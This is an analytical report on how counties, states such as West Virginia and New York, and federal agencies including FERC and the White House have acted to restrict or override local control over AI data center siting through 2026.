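Of the 445 counties, 256 had no data center project on record. Many localities seem to be preparing for projects that nobody has proposed yet. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 with no applications pending, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Counties with a recorded project were still more likely to adopt a restriction, at 27% compared with 10% of those without one. Where Miklian could date both the project's announcement and the restriction, the restriction most often came within six months of the announcement.

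Miklian examined whether early restrictions work by comparing 110 projects whose county adopted a restriction within about six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects.

| Projects | Number | Started construction by October 2026 | Adjusted gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | Baseline |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.89 lower |
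| Early restriction, earlier opposition on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.35 lower |
| Early restriction, no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.16 lower |

The raw gap between 47% and 16% is misleading. Companies announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. Miklian compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their size, which reduces the gap from about 31 points to 7.89, with a 95% interval from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher. Early restrictions may therefore prevent a good number of projects, or none. Only 15 of the restricted projects had a full year of follow-up, so the answer should become clearer in a year or two.

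Selection is also a problem, because a project that struggles to get money or power may fail whatever the county does. Of the 24 restricted projects that developers canceled, ten were canceled before the restriction, six in the same month, and only eight after it. But some projects that Miklian counts as restricted were never subject to the restriction. Independence, Missouri, exempted a Nebius project that was already under review, and a city's moratorium does not apply to a site elsewhere in the county. Including such projects would make restrictions look weaker than they are.

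Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized first, and found the opposite. This may be because residents often organize after a developer has applied for permits, when it is too late for a moratorium to stop the project. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more but let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules. The finding could also be wrong, because the sources on protests cover some places better than others. The group that did worst had only 39 projects, so a few misclassified counties could change the result.

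The abstract of Miklian's paper claims more than its tables support. It describes a strong spillover of restrictions into neighboring counties, but the test of neighbors that share an opposition group rests on five adoptions, and its interval includes zero. Miklian calls that test inconclusive in the body of the paper. The abstract also suggests that local news coverage leads to more successful resistance, but counties with and without coverage of a project adopted restrictions at almost the same rate, 11 of 82 and 10 of 82. The data do support the smaller claim that reporters in counties with at least three news outlets were more likely to have covered a project by the time it was announced.

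### The 2026 ballot measures

Voters have been much less divided than the courts. By Miklian's count, 42 questions about data centers were on local ballots in eight states on November 3, 2026, and the side that wanted fewer data centers or tighter rules won all of them, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. Voters passed all 26 binding bans, moratoria and other restrictions, and rejected all six binding measures that would have helped a project. The other ten questions were advisory. Miklian's abstract wrongly describes all 42 as data center proposals that voters rejected. Most were proposed restrictions, which voters approved.

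Other counts differ slightly, but all show nearly every measure going against data centers. Greenwood cites Ballotpedia's figure of 46 out of 47 for all of 2026 up to November 4. Ballotpedia had listed 41 measures for the general election, so about six of the 47 came earlier in the year. Without those, the tally is 40 to 1, which Merino (2026) reported the day after the election in *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*. Miklian's total is higher partly because it includes four rezoning questions in Wilmington, Ohio, as separate measures. Ballotpedia and Miklian also differ on one measure, which only Ballotpedia records as a result in favor of data centers. Some results were not final when Merino wrote, which might explain the difference.

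The votes did not follow party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote and the restrictive side won 79.7%. In Granville, Ohio, Harris won 64.7% and the restrictive side won 82.4%.

Places that vote on data centers do not represent the whole country, since the issue usually gets onto a ballot where people are already arguing about it. Polls should give a better idea of general opinion, and they find milder opposition. SoftwareSeni cites an April 2026 poll by Elon University, in North Carolina, in which 44% opposed a data center in their area and 24% supported one. About a third took neither side. Among those who took a side, about 65% were opposed, a clear majority but well below the median opposition on the November ballots.

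Council votes have also been more divided than the ballot results. In October an 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis city council on a six-to-six vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause seven to five. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, however, voted five to nothing on November 9 to extend its moratorium to June 2027.

A large majority gives a local measure political weight, but state law can still override the 26 binding restrictions that passed in November, as it overrode Longmont's voter-approved fracking ban.

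## West Virginia and New York: two opposite state decisions

A state can override local governments either to help data centers get built or to stop them. In April 2025, West Virginia barred its counties and cities from regulating the largest data centers. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for large data centers. The pause can stop a project even where the county wants it.

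### What West Virginia took from its counties

House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act, covers "high impact data centers" and microgrid districts. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §11-6N* defines a high impact data center as one that goes into service on or after July 1, 2025, with a critical IT load of at least 90 MW. That load counts only the power for servers and their supporting equipment, so the whole campus may draw much more. A microgrid district is an area of up to 2,250 acres where a private plant generates power for users inside the district or for the wholesale market, according to Mountain Media News. A district must show, among other things, a significant economic benefit to the state, according to the State of West Virginia's *Certified Microgrid Development Program* (2026).

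The state's secretary of commerce certifies both. Under the *Data Centers* section of the West Virginia code, a data center that meets the definition must notify the state, and the secretary must confirm its certification within 14 days. The definition covers size, ownership, use and starting date, but not whether the location is suitable.

Certification removes nearly all local power over the site. The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* lists what no longer applies:

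- county and city zoning, land-use, noise, lighting and view-protection rules
- local building permits, inspections and code enforcement
- local license requirements
- any state-law requirement that a city consent to state or county action on the site
- the county's or city's "legal jurisdiction" in general, apart from a few listed exceptions

Under the exceptions, the owner still pays local business taxes, service fees and utility charges, and is entitled to police and fire protection. The building must also meet the state building code, but local inspectors may not check that it does.

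These provisions override home rule, and the legislature declared that it meant to occupy the whole field of regulating certified sites. That leaves little room for the argument that saved Dryden's fracking ban in New York, where the state law, unlike West Virginia's, never mentioned zoning.

The override applies only to projects the state has certified. Other large data centers appear to remain subject to any local rules.

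### Where the property tax goes

The act also redirects most of the new property tax. When a data center raises the value of a site, the state auditor divides the regular property tax on the increase. Half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax, 30% to the host county and 10% to all counties by population. State funds for economic development grants and the electric grid get 5% each. If a campus added $10 million a year in regular property tax, the host county would get $3 million plus a small part of the $1 million that all counties share.

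The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power*, a critical fact sheet, points out that more than 99% of property tax normally stays in local communities, where it funds schools and emergency services. Its claim that the state takes more than two-thirds of the property tax from these projects is about right for the regular tax on the increase. The claim overstates the loss where a locality has an excess levy, an additional property tax, because the host community keeps that money.

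An early version of the bill sent all the revenue to the state, and lawmakers added the county share after more than three hours of testimony from local officials, according to Insurance Journal. Insurance Journal puts the other counties' share at 5%, but the code sets it at 10%.

Critics also think the tax provisions are unconstitutional. The state constitution limits the state's own property tax to one cent per $100 of value, and the Center on Budget and Policy argues that diverting local tax pushes the state over that limit. *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities Local Governments and Schools* (Allen, Bastress and O'Leary, 2025) also calls part of the act unconstitutional. Bastress is an emeritus law professor at West Virginia University. No court appears to have ruled on the argument, and a ruling against the tax provisions might leave the zoning override in place.

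### China and cyberattack

The legislature gave reasons that go well beyond West Virginia. It found that China is trying to lead the world in data centers, that national security requires the United States to "maximize computational power" at home, and that the concentration of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, invites cyberattacks and espionage. It also found that West Virginia has the least restrictive regulations in the country, and it concluded that the effects of data centers "transcend local borders".

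The cyberattack finding is a reasonable argument for building outside Loudoun County, but not for preventing a West Virginia county from limiting noise at night. The finding about effects that cross local borders is a better argument for the override, and resembles the Colorado Supreme Court's reason for treating fracking as more than a local matter. But the effects most likely to cross borders are on water, air and electricity, which state agencies already regulated. The act took away local rules on noise, lighting and buildings, which mostly affect the immediate area.

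Supporters also made an economic argument. In the House debate, Delegate Clay Riley said the bill would keep towns and counties from "stopping investment and stopping job creation". When Governor Patrick Morrisey signed it on April 30, 2025, he said it would make West Virginia the most attractive state in the country for data centers, according to the West Virginia Governor's Office.

### Tucker County: a project nobody had heard of

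On March 18, 2025, hours after Morrisey held a press conference to promote the bill, Fundamental Data, a Virginia company, applied for an air permit for a gas-fired power plant in Tucker County. The site lies between Thomas and Davis, two small towns that depend on outdoor tourism. The company redacted the number of turbines, the fuel sources and the pollution controls from the application as confidential business information.

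A resident, Pamela Moe, found the legal notice in her newspaper and emailed it to almost four dozen people. The mayor of Davis and the president of the county commission had not known about the project either. On April 13, the day after the legislature passed the final bill, nearly 300 people met in the Davis fire hall. Residents then formed a group called Tucker United and unsuccessfully petitioned the governor for a veto.

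In May the company told the Wall Street Journal that the complex could cover 10,000 acres. Its gas turbines would produce at least 750 MW for a data center, according to Schulz of West Virginia Public Broadcasting. At a public meeting in June, state air engineers said they had no control over water, noise, light or zoning. When one suggested that residents talk to local officials, someone shouted that those officials had been "cut out of the process".

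Residents could challenge only one approval, the air permit. The state's environmental agency granted it that summer, and the state Air Quality Board later rejected all but one of the citizen groups' objections, according to Schulz in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County*. The groups argue that such a large plant cannot be a "minor source" of pollution and that the redactions kept the public from checking the company's figures.

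They have not yet had a ruling on either point. On August 26, 2026, the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia (2026) dismissed the case over the final permit because it belonged in the state Supreme Court. State statutes conflict about which court hears these appeals. The groups had tried to file in both courts, but the Supreme Court did not accept the filing, according to *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals* (Howes, 2026), a press release from one of the petitioners. The Intermediate Court also dismissed as moot a second case about the redactions in the draft permit, but that question can still come up in the appeal over the final permit.

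Fundamental Data still holds a valid air permit, but by the end of August it had not applied for certification, saying the project was only "conceptual" (Coyne, 2026, *Advocacy groups to ask State Supreme court to decide jurisdiction*). Under the wording of the code, the project that made the override famous therefore does not yet benefit from it. Residents were still fighting the project in late October (Neuman, 2026, *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies*).

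In the Wheeling area, residents of the Warwood neighborhood sued in July 2026 to stop a data center at a former foundry, arguing that House Bill 2014 is unconstitutional. The state attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, quickly moved to intervene and defend the law, according to The Intelligencer's *Attorney General Intervenes in Suit Against Warwood Data Center Project* (2026). State senator Laura Wakim Chapman wrote in *Data Centers* (2026) that the announcement of the 100 MW project had "blindsided" her too. If that figure includes cooling, the project might fall below the 90 MW threshold for certification.

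### The failed amendments of 2026

Legislators tried to restore local control before the bill passed, and again a year later. In March 2025 the House rejected such an amendment by voice vote, then passed the bill 88 to 12. Before the 2026 session, Senate President Randy Smith said lawmakers would revisit the provisions on local control and taxes. Members of both parties introduced bills, but none reached a committee agenda, according to *Empty promises* (Coyne, 2026).

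Two Republican delegates, Chris Anders and Henry Dillon, then tried to amend the rules for certification. They proposed public reporting, limits on water use, protection against higher electricity rates and a 500-foot buffer zone. The amendment would also have let residents petition against projects that would significantly affect their communities. Opponents said no developer would come to the state under those conditions, and the amendment failed 87 to 6.

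House Speaker Roger Hanshaw, who also works as a lawyer, began representing a data center developer in Mason County less than a week before he voted against the amendment. Two days after the session ended, he took on Fundamental Data's defense in the Tucker County case. Anders said this might not be illegal or unethical, but that it looked "really, really bad".

Counties have since looked for other ways to act. After Google announced a data center in Putnam County, the county commission passed a resolution in September listing its expectations on utility costs, water, light and noise (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). The override probably makes these expectations unenforceable if the state certifies the project.

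Berkeley County is home to the first data center the state certified, and the president of its commission said he learned of the project only days before the public did. Federal law requires the county to control stormwater runoff, but the override seems to keep its inspectors off the site. The county asked the attorney general whether this put it at risk, and he declined to answer because of pending litigation (McElhinny, 2026, *County wants more specifics on local control of high-impact data centers*).

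### The state's answer

Morrisey's administration responded to the complaints in August 2026 by publishing the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Responsible Data Center Development Plan* (2026), which proposes an advisory council with local government members. The council would recommend statewide standards for noise and for setbacks from homes, schools and churches. But Johnson (2026) points out in *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* that the plan's main promises lack the force of law.

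The department's best argument is that counties had little power to lose. It says that before the act, more than 50 of the state's 55 counties had no way to approve, deny or regulate a hyperscale data center. If so, only a few counties, along with some cities, lost a working veto. However, hundreds of localities elsewhere responded to data centers by writing new rules, and the act prevents West Virginia counties from applying new rules to a certified site.

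The department's further claim that the act lets the state reject unsuitable projects is doubtful for data centers. Certification rules require developers to show financial capacity and disclose burdens on neighbors, but the code requires the secretary to certify any data center that meets the definition. Certification is also closer to a benefit than a permit, because a developer without it would only lose the exemption from local rules. The state has more discretion over microgrid districts, because developers must show that the district meets several economic tests. Apart from that, the state can stop a project mainly through its ordinary environmental permits.

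### Other states that limit local power

West Virginia's act is an extreme version of a wider trend. The Regulatory Review reports that several states have passed laws limiting what localities can do about data centers. Some only set deadlines or restrict the grounds for refusal, much as federal law does for cell towers. Virginia's and Pennsylvania's bars on local moratoria are much milder than West Virginia's override, because counties in those two states can still refuse to rezone land. In March 2026, Utah instead limited the tax subsidies that localities can give large data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026).

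The closest precedent for West Virginia's act is Texas's House Bill 40 on fracking, and even that law left cities some power over noise and traffic.

### New York: the bill and the order

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. It would have stopped the state for one year from issuing permits for data centers above 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Instead, on July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. WilmerHale compares the bill and the order.

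| | West Virginia's act (2025) | New York's bill (June 2026) | New York's order (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 90 MW or more of computing load | 20 MW and up | 50 MW and up |
| Effect | Ends most local regulation of certified sites | Stops permits | Stops discretionary environmental permits |
| Length | No end date for the override | One year | Up to one year |
| Electricity costs | Other customers do not pay for lines built solely for a microgrid district | Separate customer class for large data centers | State studies the effect on energy demand |
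| Host community | 30% of new regular property tax | Benefits for host communities | State guidance for local negotiations |

A discretionary permit requires an agency's judgment. The pause would almost certainly apply to a 500 MW campus, because its backup generators alone need air permits. The order does not affect data centers under 50 MW, including those between 20 and 50 MW that the bill would have covered. It also does not change local zoning, so towns can still consider and refuse projects.

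The order omits the bill's energy-efficiency goals and its separate customer class for large data centers. The customer class may be the more important omission, because it would have made it easier to charge those data centers the full cost of serving them, and that protection would have lasted after the pause ended.

During the pause, New York's Department of Public Service must study how data centers affect energy demand, air and water. The order also calls for a Community Investment Framework to guide localities as they negotiate with developers over infrastructure, childcare, direct payments, wages, local hiring and apprenticeships. As WilmerHale describes it, the study does not cover the risks from AI models.

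It is not entirely clear why Hochul chose the narrower route. In June she said that her administration had been looking at the issue before the legislature acted, and was under "enormous pressure to make some decisions on these projects". WilmerHale infers that she may have been unsure whether the concerns were well founded, or how best to regulate. She may also have wanted to keep control, since a governor can usually amend or withdraw an executive order alone, while changing a statute takes the legislature. But an order can generally direct only the executive branch, which may be why this one works through state permits.

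*How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) quotes Hochul's stated aim to "build a nation-leading regulatory framework". It draws on 17 guides and policy toolkits, so New York already has material to work from. The new part will be the evidence about the state's own grid and water.

### Maine's missing exemption

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed a bill in 2026 to ban new data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under development. She said she would otherwise have signed it.

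Some local moratoria, such as the one in Birmingham, Alabama, exempt projects already under way. In Maine, the lack of an exemption for a single project stopped a policy that both the legislature and the governor supported. An executive order would have avoided this problem because the governor could have written the exemption herself.

### Which powers each state changed

Both states' decisions reduced local choice. West Virginia removed a local veto, so a county can no longer refuse a certified data center. New York kept its existing vetoes and added one at the state level, so a town can still refuse a data center but cannot get a large campus that it wants until the pause ends.

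New York's decision is also weaker than West Virginia's. West Virginia's override has no end date, while New York's pause lasts a year at most unless extended and is meant to produce rules under which projects can go ahead.

In West Virginia, residents and local governments have lost the power to block data centers, along with most of the new tax revenue, in return for faster investment. If a campus would not have come without the override, the host county still gains, because 30% of the tax on a campus is far more than all the tax on a field. If it would have come anyway, the county has lost most of the tax gain and still has to live with the noise. Local officials also warned that the tax split would discourage counties from attracting projects, since tax revenue is a large part of what persuades a county to accept a data center.

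There is little evidence yet that the override speeds up construction. In August 2026, more than 15 months after Morrisey signed the act, West Virginia had no operating hyperscale data center. But it is too early to judge the override's effect, since a large campus takes years to build, and the state now has several announced projects.

New York has the opposite problem. A pause protects electricity customers from the cost of new power plants and lines, at least until the state decides who should pay for them, but the state may permanently lose projects to its neighbors. That loss may be smaller than developers suggest. A Brookings Institution report cited by The Regulatory Review found that data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many supporters claim.

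On balance, New York's choice is easier to correct if it proves wrong. The state will have lost some projects, but a campus built in West Virginia without a noise limit will be there for decades.

### What predicts a state's choice?

Party explains part of the difference between the two states. Republicans run West Virginia's government, and Democratic governors were willing to sign moratoria in New York and Maine. But party doesn't predict what voters want. Most of the places that voted for data center restrictions in November had backed Trump in 2024. In West Virginia, both Republicans and Democrats spoke out against data center and power line projects in June (Schulz, 2026, *Lawmakers Increasingly Voice Opposition To Energy Projects*).

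Energy may be a better predictor. West Virginia produces gas and coal, and its legislature cited these fuels as a reason to build data centers there. A data center with its own gas plant brings the state a new industry and a customer for its fuel. New York banned high-volume fracking, so it has less fuel to sell and more reason to worry about electricity bills. A decade ago, Texas and New York took positions on fracking similar to their current positions on data centers. This pattern comes from only a handful of states, however, and Pennsylvania's courts protected local zoning against a legislature that wanted gas drilling.

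Experience with data centers may also matter. West Virginia's officials describe their state as a "clean slate", and its residents turned against the act once they saw specific projects. The Center on Budget and Policy says officials in Virginia, where data centers are already common, are pushing for more regulation.

### Are states joining the localities?

The Regulatory Review reports that a growing number of states are considering their own moratoria on data centers, and links this to doubts about jobs and tax revenue and to anger over utility bills. States had been expected to override local resistance, as many did with fracking. By June 2, 2026, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data center development, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the Washington Examiner. WilmerHale counts ten moratorium bills in six states, probably using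 a narrower definition. Public opposition helps explain the trend. In a Gallup poll in early March, seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed.

Far fewer bills have become law than have been introduced, though. Maine's governor vetoed its moratorium, and New York's governor replaced the legislature's version with a weaker one. GovTech's *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (2026) reports that some lawmakers still argue that the state should capture the growth and that the risks are lower than people fear. When Morrisey presented his principles in August, the News and Sentinel's *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles* (2026) contrasted them with other states' rush toward moratoriums.

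Even West Virginia's leaders now promise local input and protection for electricity customers, which is better evidence of a shift, though the rules have hardly changed. Opponents of the act expect the legislature to consider amending it in the 2027 session. An amendment to restore local control got six votes in the House in 2026, so a much higher count next time would be a strong sign that states are moving toward giving localities more say.

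## Federal land, grid access and executive orders

The Trump administration wants AI data centers built quickly, and it controls several things they need, including federal permits, federal land and part of the process for getting electricity from the grid. It cannot make a county rezone private farmland. Only Congress could give it that power, and the large permitting law that President Trump signed in December 2026 leaves local siting decisions alone.

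| Federal action | Does it need a new law? | Effect on a county that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up federal reviews and permits | No, within existing statutes | None: the county can still refuse |
| Lease federal land to a developer | No | County zoning generally does not apply there |
| Set rules for studying large customers' effect on interstate power lines | No | None, though the project may get power sooner |
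| Lend money to a developer | No, if Congress has already funded the program | None |
| Make a county's own grants depend on accepting data centers | Usually | The county could refuse and lose the money |
| Override zoning on private land | Yes | The county would lose its veto |

### The July 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work, such as training or running models. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests: the developer has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data center that fits the definition passes the second test. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers,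 because the order also covers chip factories, gas turbines and transmission lines.

The help includes loans, grants and tax incentives. Much of the rest concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The order calls for more categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally need no detailed study. Under the order, federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost is also presumed not to trigger NEPA. A developer could therefore probably borrow $4 billion from the federal government for a $10 billion campus without an environmental review of the loan.

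Other parts of the order deal with permits. Federal wildlife agencies are to conduct a single review of common construction work over the next ten years, which could spare each project a separate review. The Army was to consider a nationwide wetland permit for data centers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to change its air, water and waste rules where they slow qualifying projects on private or federal land.

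The EPA's role may matter most, because state agencies issue most air permits under federal rules. In the summer of 2026, the EPA exempted off-grid power plants that serve data centers from some limits on acid rain pollutants, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026).

The order does not mention zoning, and it can speed up only the steps that federal agencies control.

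### Building on federal land

The July 2025 order also directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to competitively lease suitable land on military bases. That month the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers at five bases. One was Davis-Monthan, next to Tucson, Arizona, whose city council had voted against a large data center two months earlier.

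Local zoning does not bind the federal government on its own land. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state can regulate federal activities only if Congress clearly agrees. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities to get its air permits. Congress then changed the Clean Air Act so that federal facilities must follow state air rules. It has never done the same for zoning. A federal statute requires agencies to consider local zoning when they construct buildings, but a city cannot sue to enforce that requirement.

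A private company that leases federal land has a weaker claim to this protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a company mining in a national forest argued that it did not need a state permit. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, five to four. The majority assumed that federal law prevented the state from deciding what the forest land could be used for, but held that the state could still require the company to limit environmental damage. By this reasoning, a county probably could not forbid a data center on leased federal land, but the state could probably regulate its generators.

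Several cities in San Diego County have adopted data center bans or moratoria, but a political scientist interviewed in *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) thought local action had limits. The local debate includes NAVWAR, a Navy site in the city of San Diego named after the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command. If the Navy leased part of it to a data center developer, a city ban would almost certainly not apply there. The Navy, rather than the city council, could then refuse the project, and residents would have to make their case in the Navy's environmental review instead of a zoning hearing.

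The city and state would keep some influence. State air rules would apply to the generators, and local governments can tax a company's interest in leased military land. The site would also depend on pipes, roads and power lines that cross city land. But a city with a ban could still get the noise and traffic of a large data center that its voters had no say in.

Building on federal land lets some developers avoid a county's opposition, but few are likely to do so soon. The vast majority of data center projects are on private land, as Liu and colleagues point out, and remote federal land often lacks the power lines that a large campus needs.

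### Who decides how a data center gets power

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. States regulate retail sales, local distribution lines and power plants. FERC has set national rules for connecting power plants to the transmission system since 2003, but had let states set the rules for connecting customers.

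On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to speed up grid connections for data centers and other large customers, according to the National Law Review. FERC is an independent agency, but a 1977 law lets the secretary propose rules to it. Wright proposed standard national procedures for connecting large loads, the industry's term for customers that use a lot of power. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* reports that FERC had never before claimed authority over connecting retail customers and the national association of state utility regulators had urged caution.

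Both sides had a reasonable legal argument. A 500 MW campus connects directly to high-voltage lines that carry power between states, so the connection looks like transmission, which the federal government regulates. But the campus is also a retail customer of its utility, and states regulate retail sales.

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which run the transmission system in much of the country, instead of adopting the rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026) concluded in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the commission had stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC explained that the operators differ too much for a single solution. It gave them 60 days to defend their current rules for large customers or propose better ones.

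FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) sets out the new division of authority. The order is directed at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30,000 MW of the increase. In the order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study a large customer's effect on the transmission system. It reasoned that these studies determine which new lines the grid needs, and that the cost of those lines goes into transmission rates, which FERC already controls.

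FERC acknowledged three powers that states keep:

- the terms on which utilities sell power to large customers
- the choice of which companies may sell power to them
- "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project"

A 500 MW campus in PJM's territory would therefore still need zoning approval from its county and a contract with a state-regulated utility. The utility would then request transmission service for the campus. Under FERC's rules, PJM and the owner of the lines would study whether the system could carry the extra power. FERC suggested that the operators finish this study in 60 to 90 days. The county could still stop the project by refusing to rezone the land.

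The orders alone changed no operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC could still go further. It said it did not yet need to settle its authority over other parts of the process, and McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that FERC left open the case on Wright's national proposal. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators did not find their own, as quoted in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

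FERC has since protected state authority too. On October 9 it rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had proposed to cut power at times to large customers that did not bring matching new power plants. The commission found that this intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. By mid-November grid operators had filed new proposals. PJM's would study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than 60 to 90 days, though it would cover power plants as well.

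FERC wants each large customer's utility to sign an agreement with a minimum payment tied to the megawatts requested, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026). The payment would reduce what other customers pay for the grid. Higher electricity bills are among the most common complaints about data centers, so the payment might weaken local opposition more than any other part of the proceeding or any change to permits would.

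Faster studies could also put more pressure on counties. In Hill County, Texas, and Chatham County, North Carolina, developers needed proof of local approval to keep their places in line for power. If other grid operators require similar proof and process their queues faster, more county boards will face a developer's deadline. But the June orders do not apply to either county, because FERC does not regulate most of the Texas grid in this way, and much of the Southeast, including most of North Carolina, has no regional grid operator.

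### What the White House offered to leave alone

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told his advisers to draft a preemption law that exempts data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. The order's other parts have no such exemption. They set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An ordinary data center moratorium is hard to describe as an AI law, but a state permit that depended on safety tests of the developer's models might count as one.

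The White House published the advisers' proposal in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework* (2026). It recommends a single national standard for AI that would displace burdensome state laws but preserve states' zoning authority, including their power to "determine the placement of AI infrastructure". Because counties get their zoning power from the states, this is the administration's clearest statement that it does not want to override local vetoes.

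The framework mentions only zoning and placement, so it is less clear whether it would protect special rules on a data center's noise, water or electricity. A separate passage preserves "laws of general applicability", which should protect a noise limit that covers every industrial site, but a limit written only for data centers would be more exposed.

The framework also does not stop a state from overriding its own counties. West Virginia's law, which ends most local regulation of certified data centers, is consistent with the framework because the state is using its own authority over placement.

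The framework also recommends barring states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. If a state allowed a campus only on the condition that the company test its models for dangerous abilities, the state would call this a decision about placement, while the company would call it regulation of AI development. The framework does not settle whether such a condition would count as regulation of AI development.

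### What a federal override could look like

Congress has overridden state and local siting decisions before, most strongly for interstate natural gas pipelines. A company that wants to build one applies to FERC for a certificate. If FERC finds that the public needs the pipeline, local zoning cannot block it, and since 1947 the company has been able to go to court to take land that owners will not sell.

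In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court extended this power to land in which a state has an interest. FERC had approved a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, and the route crossed land that New Jersey owned or had protected for conservation. New Jersey argued that a private company could not sue a state without its consent. The Court ruled five to four for the company. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the states had accepted the federal power to take land when they ratified the Constitution, and that the federal government had always been able to give that power to private companies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that Congress could not use its power over commerce to let private companies sue a state.

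PennEast canceled the pipeline three months later because it still lacked water permits from New Jersey. The Natural Gas Act preserves states' rights under the Clean Water Act, so a state could still stop the project even though it could not refuse the route. The December 2026 permitting law weakens those rights by limiting states' ability to challenge projects over water quality, according to Liu and colleagues.

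A similar law for data centers would let a federal agency certify the 500 MW campus over the county's objection. Preempting the zoning would be enough, because the developer usually has a willing seller and would rarely need the power to take land.

Congress has been more cautious with power lines. After a huge blackout in 2003, it passed a law in 2005 that let the Energy Department identify areas with too few lines. Within those areas, FERC could approve a line if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. FERC read this to include cases where the state had rejected the line. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court disagreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that a state that rejects a line within a year has made a decision, and that FERC's reading would have let states keep their authority only by approving lines.

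Congress changed the law in 2021 so that FERC can also act after a state refuses. By then FERC had not approved any lines under the original version. It wrote rules for the new power in 2024, and the December 2026 law further reduces states' ability to delay certain interstate lines.

For data centers, a backstop like the 2005 version would affect only counties that never decide. One like the 2021 version would let a developer appeal any refusal to the federal government. Both would be milder than a pipeline certificate, because the developer would have to apply to the local government first.

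The case for overriding local vetoes is weaker for data centers than for pipelines or power lines. A pipeline needs an unbroken route, so one state can cut off customers in other states by blocking it, but a developer refused a data center site can usually build elsewhere.

### The president's case and the bills in Congress

Trump has mostly tried to persuade states and localities to accept data centers. A day after Governor Hochul paused large projects in New York in July 2026, he called the pause a "terrible decision" and demanded that she reverse it. She refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). His demand had no legal force, since no federal statute lets a president reverse a state's pause on its own permits. A week later he told technology companies, "You have to convince your communities how great these things are" (Raw Story,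 2026, *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints*). In August he was still promoting data centers' jobs and tax revenue while governors moved to restrict new projects (St. George, 2026, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*).

Members of Congress, including some in Trump's party, have mostly moved the other way. In three months they introduced more than a dozen bills to study or restrict data centers, none of them likely to pass, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium. Two Republicans have written narrower bills to protect local control.

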